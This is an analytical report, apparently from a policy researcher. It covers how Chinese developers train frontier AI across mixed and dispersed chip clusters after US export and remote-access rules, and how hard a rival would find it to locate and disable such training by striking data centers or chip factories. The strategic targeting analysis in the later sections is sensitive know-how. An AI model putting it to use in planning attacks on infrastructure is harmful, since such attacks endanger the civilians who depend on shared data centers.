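Suppose a developer has 1,000 Nvidia H800s and adds 1,000 Ascend 910Bs, which are about a third as fast. If the software gives every chip an equal share of each batch, the H800s finish early and wait. The 2,000 chips then do as much work as 670 H800s, so the developer would have been better off without the Ascends. If the software instead divides the batch in proportion to speed, the 2,000 chips can in theory do as much work as 1,340 H800s.

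Engineers have to divide the model to suit each chip's memory as well as its speed. A 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory, an H20 has 96 and a 910C has 128. A piece of the model that fills a 910C is therefore too big for a 910B, and using pieces small enough for the 910B would leave half of the 910C's memory empty.

Number formats are another obstacle. Recent Nvidia chips can train partly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but the A100 and the Ascend 910 series have no circuits for them. A run that includes the older chips must either use 16 bits throughout, which can halve the speed of the newer ones, or convert numbers between formats. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports 8-bit floating-point numbers. DeepSeek said in August 2025 that it had chosen the 8-bit format of its V3.1 model to suit the next generation of Chinese chips, according to Huxiu.

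The most serious incompatibility between different makers' chips is in the software, and rewriting a model's code removes only part of it. Each maker has its own library for exchanging data between chips, and an Ascend processor normally cannot join an exchange that Nvidia's library is running. Tang Daosheng of Tencent told China Securities Journal that managing clusters of different chips as one system was a particularly hard part of building the computing network.

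Several projects try to hide these differences from developers. FlagOS, open-source software from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 chips from 21 makers, and engineers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). This makes it easier to move a model between makes of chip, but running one training job on several makes at once is harder. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink platform is designed to do this with a common communication protocol and its own scheduling, Huanqiu reports.

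Spreading training across sites can make it easier to mix different makes of chip. If each site has only one make, the fastest and most frequent exchanges stay within one maker's software. Only gradients or parameters have to pass between makes, and engineers can convert those to an agreed format. With low-communication training, a site with slower chips can also do fewer steps between exchanges. In *Di-PS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a system for asynchronous training across clusters with different hardware. They are from China's National Key Laboratory of Parallel and Distributed Computing, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a university in Singapore.

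Developers can also avoid mixing chips within one calculation by giving each kind a different task. Fang Lei of DataCanvas says companies are trying top GPUs for training alongside other chips for inference. In reinforcement learning, the H20s and weaker Chinese chips could generate attempts at problems while a cluster of better chips updates the model.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Reports that a model was "trained on domestic chips" can refer to very different amounts of computing. A model first learns from an enormous collection of text in pretraining, the most demanding phase. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems, usually with much less computing. Shen (2026) wrote in June, in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, that none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips.

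Since then, there has been more evidence of pretraining on a large scale:

| Model | Developer | Chinese accelerators | Phase on those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 50,000, make not stated | All training |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All training |
| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | Number not stated | Pretraining |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training |

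China Telecom's model is the best documented of these. It has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. In late November 2026 the company broadcast live data from the training system for three days, showing more than 8,000 Ascend processors running. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei adapted the model to the chips' strengths, which raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent, according to Chi and Xu.

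By rated performance, the 8,192 processors equal about 6,300 H100s. Meituan, a food delivery company, used six times as many processors. If each had half the rating of an H100, its cluster had about 25 EFLOPS. Meituan finished LongCat-2.0 in the same month as Shen's article, so the two reports are compatible only if LongCat-2.0 doesn't count as a top model. Chinese companies can now complete pretraining on tens of thousands of domestic chips, but it is less clear that they can produce their best models that way.

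Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips can be difficult, as DeepSeek found. In 2025 Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help train its R2 reasoning model on Ascend chips. The Financial Times, cited by Huxiu, reported that the work ran into instability, software problems and slow connections between chips, and that the model's release was repeatedly delayed. DeepSeek later used Ascend chips for post-training the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro, which was an advance but does not establish which chips it used for pretraining.

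Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, described the market in much the same terms in July. Since then, Chinese companies have announced larger clusters. The chipmaker Moore Threads and JD Cloud plan one with 100,000 Chinese-made GPUs, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). ChinaTalk rates the chips that Moore Threads had sold by mid-2025 at 15 percent of an H100, so 100,000 of those would equal only 15,000 H100s, though the company will presumably use newer and faster ones.

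### Training on rented chips abroad

Until recently, Chinese companies could get access to good chips more easily by renting them abroad. US rules restricted sales to China but not rentals elsewhere, so a company in Beijing could legally train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

In an early case of training abroad, Huxiu reports, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 60 hard disks in their suitcases. The disks held 80 terabytes of training data for about 300 servers that their employer had rented. Sending the data over the internet might have taken months. The engineers needed to bring back only the finished parameters, which took up a few hundred gigabytes. Later teams stayed in China and controlled the clusters remotely. Many companies did their pretraining abroad and served their Chinese users from data centers in China.

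By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times article summarized in Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. Offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20. Data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from 10 megawatts of running equipment in 2021 to more than 900 at the end of 2025.

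Some companies used chips much farther away. ByteDance rented 2,304 Nvidia B200s in Glomfjord, a small town in northern Norway with cheap hydropower. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, these chips have nearly the same rated computing power as the 8,192 Ascend processors that China Telecom used for its model.

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models abroad despite the network delay. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this rented capacity for large-scale training because of that delay, but delay between a customer and a data center hardly affects a run inside the center. It would matter if a company tried to combine many foreign sites in one run.

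DeepSeek is the main exception. It kept its main training in China while competitors rented chips abroad, and it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, searched worldwide for chips and agreed to rent Nvidia B300s in Indonesia from 2027 for about $150 million, reportedly to train its next flagship model.

### The remote-access rule

On November 19, 2026, the United States closed most of this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop companies from getting around its chip controls through computers in third countries (BIS 2026). An exporter now needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes.

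"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit equals

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

To keep a million H100-equivalents abroad under this limit, Chinese companies would need space in more than 1,300 separate data centers. Connecting small sites would not help them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the sum of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work over a network. American regulators have therefore anticipated that a customer could use several sites as one machine.

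The rule controls shipments of chips, so it affects existing data centers less directly. Those that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, but few operators will want to lose access to new Nvidia chips to keep one group of customers. The government also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain American-owned users.

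Companies reacted quickly, and Oracle acted before the rule appeared. On November 4 it canceled a five-year, $7 billion lease with Tencent for about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia after US officials objected. Moonshot has since given up its Indonesian lease, and lenders have frozen loans for some projects in the region, according to Huxiu.

This is good evidence that training capacity abroad is shrinking. The evidence that training is moving to the hubs is less direct. Huxiu's author argues that the Ascend clusters there were ready in advance for work returning from abroad, but doesn't say how many training runs have moved. The hubs will also have little room for those runs, because serving the more than 200 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao already takes computing power away from training.

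Legal purchases of H200s would also bring training back to China, since the chips would go into Chinese data centers. Whichever chips companies use, a larger share of Chinese frontier training will probably take place in China from 2027.

### Trials between Chinese data centers

Chinese engineers were interested in cross-site training well before the rule. In August 2025 the Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing and their partners published a white paper, *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*. It argues that models with one to ten trillion parameters will need tens of thousands of accelerators, or even a hundred thousand, and that putting that many accelerators in one cluster creates serious technical and energy problems. Fang told China Securities Journal that Chinese chips limit how powerful a single site can become, but that linking scattered sites could still support large training runs.

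The available details of the main trials vary a great deal. A dash marks missing information:

| Trial | Distance | Accelerators | Model size | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPipe | 120 km | 64 Ascend 910B | 13 and 72 billion | Not measured |
| China Telecom | 120 km | 1,024 GPUs | 175 billion | More than 95% |
| China Telecom | 500 km | 1,024 GPUs | 177 billion | — |
| DeepLink | About 1,500 km, unconfirmed | — | — | — |
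| Future Network facility | 2,000 km, claimed | — | — | 98%, claimed |

*GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications with help from Huawei, spread a model's layers over three data centers. Optical links between them carried 3.2 Tbit/s in total. Like CrossPipe, the software lets the chips work on additional microbatches while data is in transit, and it sets the number based on the delay, the bandwidth and the free memory on each chip.

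Compared with a standard pipeline schedule across the same sites, GeoPipe cut idle time by up to 79 percent but shortened each step by only about 9 percent. The standard schedule had probably left the chips idle for just 11 to 13 percent of the time, leaving little to save. Dai and colleagues compared two schedules for split training; they did not compare split training with training in one building. To test the optical link, they halved the speed of a switch port to create congestion. With flow control on, no packets had to be resent.

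China Telecom ran larger trials. It trained a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 1,024 GPUs joined by 120 kilometers of installed fiber. Both the pipeline method and data parallelism reached more than 95 percent of the speed of training in one place, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. The company later repeated the trial over 500 kilometers with a slightly larger model. It described this as the industry's first pilot commercial deployment, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*.

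A 120-kilometer link is about long enough to join Hohhot with Ulanqab, both in the Inner Mongolia hub. With 500 kilometers of fiber, a carrier could probably join neighboring clusters in different hubs, such as Gui'an and Chongqing, which are about 350 kilometers apart in a straight line. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 run covered twice the 500-kilometer distance with three times as many GPUs, so the Chinese results are quite plausible.

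DeepLink is the most ambitious trial because it combines long distance with mixed chips. The Shanghai AI Laboratory released the method in July 2025 and said it supports stable training over long periods, according to PANews' *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory releases ultra-large-scale cross-domain mixed training technology solution* (2025). The distance usually given, 1,500 kilometers, lacks firm confirmation. By March 2026 the laboratory had connected a DeepLink platform to China's main supercomputing and AI centers, Xinhua reported. That platform serves scientific computing and assigns work to many kinds of machine, which can be done without training one model across all of them.

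The claim about the Future Network facility is weaker still. This research network connects computing centers in 40 cities with more than 55,000 kilometers of fiber, and people often credit it with a 2,000-kilometer computing pool that is 98 percent as efficient as a single data center. Intelligent CIO APAC's *China brings Future Network Experimental Facility into operation* mentions neither that percentage nor any training run. It reports that the network moved 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in about 1.6 hours. That works out at

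72 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 5,760 seconds = 100 Gbit/s

That is fast enough for moving data or checkpoints, but far too slow for exchanging a trillion-parameter model's gradients at every step.

China Mobile's best-known result is also a data transfer. Its engineers sent data over 5,000 kilometers at 70 Gbit/s with a form of RDMA that tolerates lost packets, according to China Electronics News. The company lists training on mixed chips as a separate technology under development. China Unicom has no cross-site result comparable to China Telecom's, only the general claim about its CubeAI platform.

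It is unclear how long any of the training trials lasted. A test of a few hours is enough to measure speed, but a frontier training run has to keep going for months despite chip failures and cable interruptions.

### From 1,024 chips to a frontier run

The size of a training run follows from

total compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

China Telecom's trials had 1,024 GPUs. If these were as fast as H100s and reached 40 percent of their rating for 100 days, they would perform

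1,024 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The illustrative frontier run of 10²⁷ operations is almost 300 times as large. With A100s, the ratio would be about 900. The largest American runs of 2026 may need more than 10²⁷ operations.

The comparison looks different for a Chinese model from the previous year. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 after training it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token, so pretraining took roughly

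6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

A cluster as large as the one in China Telecom's cross-site trials could have trained K2, one of China's best models of mid-2025, in about three months, although K2's design would put different demands on the network than GPT-3's.

To complete 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 40 percent utilization, a developer would need about 290 EFLOPS of accelerators, or 305 if splitting the run cost 5 percent of its speed. The number of hubs depends on how much each one has and how much of that can work together. The eight hubs had an average of about 220 EFLOPS each in mid-2026. The most powerful group of matching chips in China, the Ascend 910C, accounts for just over a quarter of the country's AI computing power, so a quarter is a reasonable guess for the matching share of a hub:

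| AI capacity of each hub | Hubs needed if all chips work together | Hubs needed if a quarter do |
|---|---|---|
| 120 EFLOPS, as in Hohhot in mid-2026 | 3 | 11 |
| 220 EFLOPS, the average of the eight hubs | 2 | 6 |
| 384 EFLOPS, Hohhot's target for the end of 2026 | 1 | 4 |

The most realistic of these answers for 2026 is that the run would need six of the eight hubs. This still assumes that owners would make every matching chip available, including those now serving customers. If the 910C performs at the level DeepSeek found rather than its rated level, the run would need all eight hubs.

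The run would need about 400,000 of the estimated 650,000 Ascend 910C chips in China. Six hubs would each need about 67,000, slightly more accelerators than the Zhengzhou cluster has. The links between clusters would become the main problem only once a developer had six clusters of that size.

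## What a rival would have to find and destroy

A Chinese frontier training run in 2026 might occupy six clusters of about 67,000 accelerators each, in six different hubs. To destroy most of that computing power, a rival would have to attack more places than if it were all at one site. But interrupting the run might be easier, because losing any one cluster could be enough.

### How many sites an attacker must hit

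Suppose a country has n equal sites and an attacker strikes k of them once each. If every attack has a chance p of disabling its site, the average share of computing power that survives is

surviving share = 1 − kp/n

With ten sites and p at 90 percent, eight attacks leave 28 percent of the total and nine leave 19 percent, so an attacker who wants to cut it to 20 percent needs nine.

For sites of different sizes, kp/n becomes p times the combined share of the sites under attack. Suppose one site holds half of the computing power and five others hold a tenth each. Five attacks, on the large site and four of the small ones, leave

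1 − 0.9 × (0.5 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.19

or the same 19 percent.

The averages don't show how the risks differ. Nine attacks on ten equal sites have a 77 percent chance of cutting the country's computing power to a fifth or less, while five attacks on the uneven sites have an 85 percent chance. But the large site has a one in ten chance of surviving, which would leave the country with at least 60 percent of its computing power. An attacker who noticed in time would presumably strike that site again.

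A large site can also contain several targets. If the site with half of the computing power consists of five buildings that an attacker must strike separately, the country again has ten equal targets and the attacker needs nine attacks. A map with one dot per campus can therefore understate the effort required, unless the buildings share something vital, such as a power supply.

### Why dispersal needs spare capacity

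If a run needs all eight of its sites and each has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that nothing interrupts it is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Spare sites improve these odds:

| Sites available | Sites the run needs | Extra computing power | Chance that enough sites survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 90% |
| 8 | 8 | None | 43% |
| 8 | 7 | 14% | 81% |
| 8 | 6 | 33% | 96% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 99% |

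A training run spread across eight sites is safer than one in a single building only if at least two of the eight are spares. Dispersal does make spares cheaper. Adding two spare sites to the six that the run needs increases the computing power the developer must own by a third, while a run at one large site needs a complete duplicate elsewhere.

A training run without spare capacity might only slow down when it loses sites. If it loses one of eight sites halfway through a planned 100 days, and its training method lets the other seven continue from a checkpoint, the remaining 50 days of work would take about 57 days, or 100 days if it loses four sites.

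The table treats the sites' failures as independent, but an attacker can strike several at once. Cloud companies group their data centers into "availability zones", which back each other up in case of a fire or power failure. If three zones each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, two or more would fail together only about 3 percent of the time. In March 2026 Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three zones in the United Arab Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The standard recovery plans failed because the losses were simultaneous. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected repairs to take a long time because of the physical damage.

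*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to make geographic dispersion a priority. China's hubs are much farther apart than the zones within a single cloud region, so one regional attack would be less likely to disable several of them.

China's spare capacity is harder to establish. The illustrative run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 400,000 of the country's estimated 650,000 Ascend 910C processors, which leaves 250,000 on paper. ChinaTalk's estimate of demand assumes that only about 20 percent of all Chinese-controlled AI chips are working at any moment. The analyst used that assumption to calculate the total stock, so it isn't independent evidence of a far larger reserve of idle machines. The other 80 percent also includes chips in transit and clusters that technicians are still setting up.

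The same estimate puts the chips set aside for training at only about 128,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the total. All Chinese training in a year comes to 298 million H100-hours. At 40 percent of rated speed, that is

298 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ operations

or less than half of the illustrative run. To attempt such a run at all, a developer would have to take chips from other work, and after an attack it would have to take more from the same places.

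New chips are another reserve. Huawei is expected to make 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, or about 36,000 a month. If the developer got all of them, it could replace a destroyed cluster of 67,000 in about two months, so an attacker who left the factories running would gain little more than that delay.

### Finding the sites of one run

Frontier data centers are hard to hide because they draw hundreds of megawatts and large amounts of cooling water at fixed locations, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* explains. The article summarizes *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The paper compares tracking data centers to how each side in the Cold War kept lists of the other's aircraft, airfields and missile silos.

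The comparison to missile silos fits the buildings better than the training runs. A silo has only one purpose, while a data center can train a model one month and handle customers' queries the next.

Satellite images show when construction began, how many buildings there are and what cooling equipment they have. Epoch AI uses the images to estimate a site's power, computing capacity and cost, and FAS recommends them as an independent check on permits and company publications.

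An analyst can use a site's power use to estimate the most chips it could hold. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per processor. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site could have at most about 63,000 such chips. For a Chinese site, the analyst would also have to know the make of chip, because performance per watt differs so much. Cooling is a further clue, because racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, so older data centers can't take them without rebuilding.

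Procurement and company records can show who owns a site and what is inside. Strider and SCSP linked China's AI data centers to 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, of which 228 were companies, 77 were government bodies and 13 were universities or research institutes. They also listed 60 of the programs used at a center in Chengdu, 49 of them foreign. But these records show what a site bought, often years ago, and little about what it is computing now. Companies that build data centers for their own use may publish almost nothing.

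Even good estimates of every site would not show which sites share a training run. Epoch AI cautions that buildings at the same site may or may not be networked together. High power use doesn't identify training either, since serving customers also keeps machines busy.

The best outside clue is probably the traffic between sites, but its usefulness depends on the training method. Two hubs that exchange a two-terabyte gradient every ten seconds need unusually large links and use them at regular intervals. With low-communication training, traffic for the same model might average 67 Gbit/s, about 0.2 percent of what one modern fiber can carry. Kryś and colleagues suggest that authorities could look for training runs split across sites by monitoring how much data a computing center exchanges and with which addresses. They expect this to be difficult unless cloud providers share information, and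 note that a developer could delay its exchanges to disguise the pattern.

Kryś and colleagues had regulators in mind, who could require providers to cooperate. A foreign intelligence service would have to obtain the same information from Chinese carriers in secret. An informant at the developer might be more useful to it than traffic data.

Secrecy about which sites are hosting a training run protects it much better against lasting damage than against interruption. Suppose a run uses six of 20 possible sites and the attacker cannot tell which six. If the run needs all six, attacking three sites at random, with a 90 percent chance of success at each, would still have a 63 percent chance of interrupting it. To cut the run's computing power to a fifth, however, the attacker would have to strike 18 of the 20 sites, compared with six if it knew which ones to choose. On average, 12 or 13 of those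 18 would not be hosting the run.

An attacker could also be wrong about whether a dangerous project exists. In a scenario from AI Frontiers, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, but China is only getting ready to launch a nationwide cloud computing service, similar to the national computing network. An attacker could also miss a real project, because a better algorithm might produce a breakthrough without any new buildings. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less hardware than they expected.

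### Civilian users and distance from the coast

Most work in Chinese AI data centers is civilian. ChinaTalk estimates that serving users takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Business software is the largest category, at 50,000, and recommendation systems for shopping and video apps take another 30,000. Government surveillance, military-related uses and industrial systems together take 45,000, though this is the least certain of the estimates. If it is about right, military work takes up less than a fifth of the total.

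Some sites openly serve both military and civilian customers. The general-purpose Chengdu center, for example, advertises "smart military" products, including drone development and image analysis for combat. Cloud companies usually keep military and civilian data on the same machines and separate them with software, according to the national security law site Lawfare. An attacker could then argue that the machines make an "effective contribution" to military action, which is part of the test for a lawful target.

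*Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces this problem to armed forces' growing dependence on commercial cloud providers. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, Iran's attacks in March 2026 were the first physical attacks on public cloud infrastructure. RUSI thinks such attacks make strategic sense when a data center hosts military work, and expects other states to follow Iran's example.

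Finding a military use would not settle whether an attack was lawful. A legal analysis in Just Security also discusses the precautions an attacker must take if civilians depend on the same site. The analysis emphasizes that Iran's attacks took place during an international armed conflict. A strike to prevent superintelligence might instead begin a war, so the attacker would first have to justify using force at all under the United Nations Charter.

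The attacker might not learn whether it had achieved its aim. Weeks after the attacks in the Gulf, The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the damaged Amazon sites served military or civilian customers, or whether the strikes had hindered any army's use of AI.

China's inland hubs would be harder to reach than the data centers in the Gulf, which were within range of cheap drones. An attacker would have to cross far more defended territory to strike the western clusters than to reach the outskirts of Shanghai, and the defenders would have more time to respond. In most cases the attacker would also need more capable forces, which fewer countries have.

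Putting data centers far inland also makes an attack on them easier to misread. In 2021 American researchers found large fields of new missile silos in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. Chinese commanders who detected an attack heading toward those regions could not be sure whether it was aimed at data centers or nuclear forces. A rival might therefore prefer covert sabotage, and distance from the coast gives no protection against that.

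### A model of strikes on AI computing

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long attacks on computing power would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. It measures progress in "effective compute", the number of operations a developer can perform multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the operations, effective compute doubles even with no new chips.

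The calculation has four parts:

1. It sets a target for effective compute. One target corresponds to an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and another to superintelligence.
2. It forecasts the growth of the world's computing power and divides it between countries and sites, partly with Epoch AI's databases.
3. It estimates how fast algorithms improve. More computing power speeds this up, because people and AI systems can run more experiments.
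4. It removes computing power on a chosen date and calculates a new timeline. The delay is the difference between the dates on which the two timelines reach the target.

The scenarios differ in what the attacker destroys and for how long:

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50–90% of existing computing power, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply only | The leading chip and packaging factories | Peak delay almost ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
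| Medium | Both of these | Similar peak, but late attacks remain effective for longer |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new computing power every month | Much longer delay |

In these scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of at most three years. Across all attack dates, the delays are roughly one to five years. Even these delays would require attacking several dozen data centers and factories, some with several buildings or power connections that an attacker would have to disable separately.

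China would have an even harder task against the United States, because it would have to destroy many more sites with forces less able to operate far from home.

### Why destroyed computing power comes back

The weak effect of attacking data centers follows from how quickly countries add new ones. Take a country's computing power before the attack as 1, and let G be the level it would have reached some time later without an attack. If the attack destroys a share f and new chips keep arriving as planned, the country has

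G − f

China's official total grew by 37 percent in the first half of 2026. At that pace, an attack that destroyed 90 percent would have these effects:

| Time after the attack | Computing power without the attack | Computing power after the attack | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.00 | 0.10 | 44 months |
| 1 year | 1.88 | 0.98 | 12 months |
| 2 years | 3.52 | 2.62 | 6 months |
| 3 years | 6.61 | 5.71 | 3 months |

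The setback is the time by which China's computing power lags behind its original schedule. After a year, China would have nearly as much computing power as on the day of the attack. This calculation is simpler than the strike model's because it leaves out improvements in algorithms and the experiments China could not run in the meantime. Those lost experiments would add to the delay.

The assumption that new chips arrive on schedule favors the defender. Destroyed buildings also need replacing, which takes nearly two years for the largest sites, based on Epoch AI's construction times. Private investors and insurers might refuse to pay for more sites after an attack, but the strike model assumes that the defender's government spends whatever is needed to stay on schedule. That assumption is perhaps more realistic for China, where state-owned carriers and local governments already finance much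 of the construction.

### Why chip factories are better targets early on

If an attack stopped all production of new chips but left every data center untouched, the country's computing power would stay at the same level instead of growing to 6.61 times that level in three years. It would then have 85 percent less computing power than it would have had without the attack.

There are also fewer factories to attack. In the strike model, fewer than about ten plants make and package the world's most advanced AI chips, and their loss would eliminate more than 90 percent of new computing power for years. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2026 that chip production was already limiting the growth of AI computing and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Production also depends on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which were the bottlenecks in 2025, according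 to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Destroying chip factories no longer stops a project once the developer has installed all the chips it needs for superintelligence. An attacker would therefore gain the most by striking early, when there is the least evidence that the rival is close to a dangerous result. A government would find it hard to justify an attack on so little evidence to its citizens and allies.

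The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use, and China buys and smuggles chips made there, so either country would damage its own supply by destroying TSMC's plants. The factories that matter to a rival of China are therefore the Chinese ones, mainly those of SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei.

Export controls already achieve some of the same effect without violence, so a rival that can impose them has less reason to bomb a factory. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

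### Giving the surviving chips to one project

After an attack, a government could take over the remaining computing power and give it to its leading AI project. In the strike model, that project receives 90 percent of all surviving and future computing power. It also stops serving customers, work that had taken up as much as 37 percent of the leading company's best hardware.

Suppose the project had a fifth of the country's computing power before an attack that destroyed half of everything. It would now get

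0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

of the original total, more than twice what it had before. The attack would reduce the project's computing power only if it destroyed more than 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 78 percent, of the country's total.

In the model, this reallocation nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. After a minimal attack on the chip supply, the leading project can be ahead of its original schedule. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the American government into creating a stronger AI project than the market would have produced.

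China would benefit less, because it uses so many different kinds of chips. If only a quarter of the surviving computing power can work together on one training run, the 45 percent in the example shrinks to 11 percent of the original total. That is about half of what the project had before, assuming all its own chips matched. The rest could still run smaller experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. The government would also need time to move customers off the machines and adapt the software.

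### How well the model fits China

The strike model starts with China holding about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, based on ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 20 million worldwide. That share falls to 9 percent without the million or so that Chinese companies rent abroad, which an attack on Chinese territory would not hit.

The model also uses 9 percent for the date of the attack, but for a different reason. It assumes that the United States will by then have cut off part of China's imports, smuggling and rentals. Epoch's customs-based estimate of October 2026 is that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The 9 percent figure is therefore reasonable for now, though ChinaTalk's low and high estimates imply anything from about 6 to 15 percent. China's share could fall if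 Huawei remains short of memory, or rise if the United States approves large sales of the H200.

A smaller share leaves an attacker less to destroy and China further from the target. How fast China makes up the losses depends on growth, not on the share.

The assumption about concentration is weaker. In the model, a few dozen sites hold most of a country's computing power because the largest builders put ever more chips at each site. Globaia notes that open sources confirm few Chinese sites. The data behind this pattern are therefore mainly American, and the model has to extrapolate for China.

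The available evidence suggests that Chinese sites are less concentrated. The ChinaTalk estimates imply that China has about 4.7 million accelerators of all makes. At the end of 2025, it had 42 clusters of roughly 10,000 or more. Together these would hold 9 percent of the accelerators if each had only 10,000, and 54 percent if each had 60,000, as Zhengzhou's does. An attacker who destroyed all 42 might therefore leave most of China's chips intact, although many of the remaining chips would be weak or scattered, and some companies may have large clusters that officials don't count.

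Individual Chinese sites are also small by American standards. Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7 percent of the estimated computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. But because each site is small, destroying any one of them would achieve little.

Chinese companies are building gigawatt parks. Once a few of them are running, the model's few dozen targets would become a realistic count for China too.

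## What scattered sites still depend on in common

An attacker who cannot reach dozens of sites might look for something many of them share. Data centers a thousand kilometers apart can still depend on the same power grid, cables, software, chip design or engineers, and a failure in any of these could stop several sites at once.

Spare sites don't protect against this. If S is the chance that enough sites survive their separate risks, and c is the chance that something they all need fails, the chance that a run continues is

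(1 − c) × S

If a training run needs six of eight sites, and each site has an independent 10 percent risk of failing, the chance that enough sites work is 96 percent. Adding a 5 percent risk of a shared failure that stops all the sites at once lowers that chance to 91 percent, and adding spare sites cannot raise it above 95 percent.

Most failures of shared systems stop work without destroying accelerators. After a blackout, a training run can resume from its last checkpoint on the same machines, whereas a destroyed data center may take years to replace.

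### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three availability zones in the United Arab Emirates, the clearest real example of sites failing together. Drones hit two facilities in the UAE directly, while the damage in Bahrain came from a strike nearby. The attacks also cut power, and water from fire-suppression systems did further damage.

IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces the status updates that Amazon posted over the first three days of the outage. The first Emirati zone lost power on the afternoon of March 1, local time. Amazon's main storage service, designed to survive the loss of one zone, continued to work normally. A second zone failed less than a day later, and many attempts to store or retrieve data then failed. Programs already running in the third zone kept going, but customers could not start new ones. The main database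 service and the tools for controlling machines also broke down. Amazon concentrated on storage and the database because many of its other services depend on them.

The outage disrupted three large banks, several payment companies and the ride-hailing and food delivery app Careem, according to TeleGeography. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers eventually resumed work in other parts of the world, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally send their data abroad and had to wait. A backup with another company nearby might not have been safe either. About a month later, an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy.

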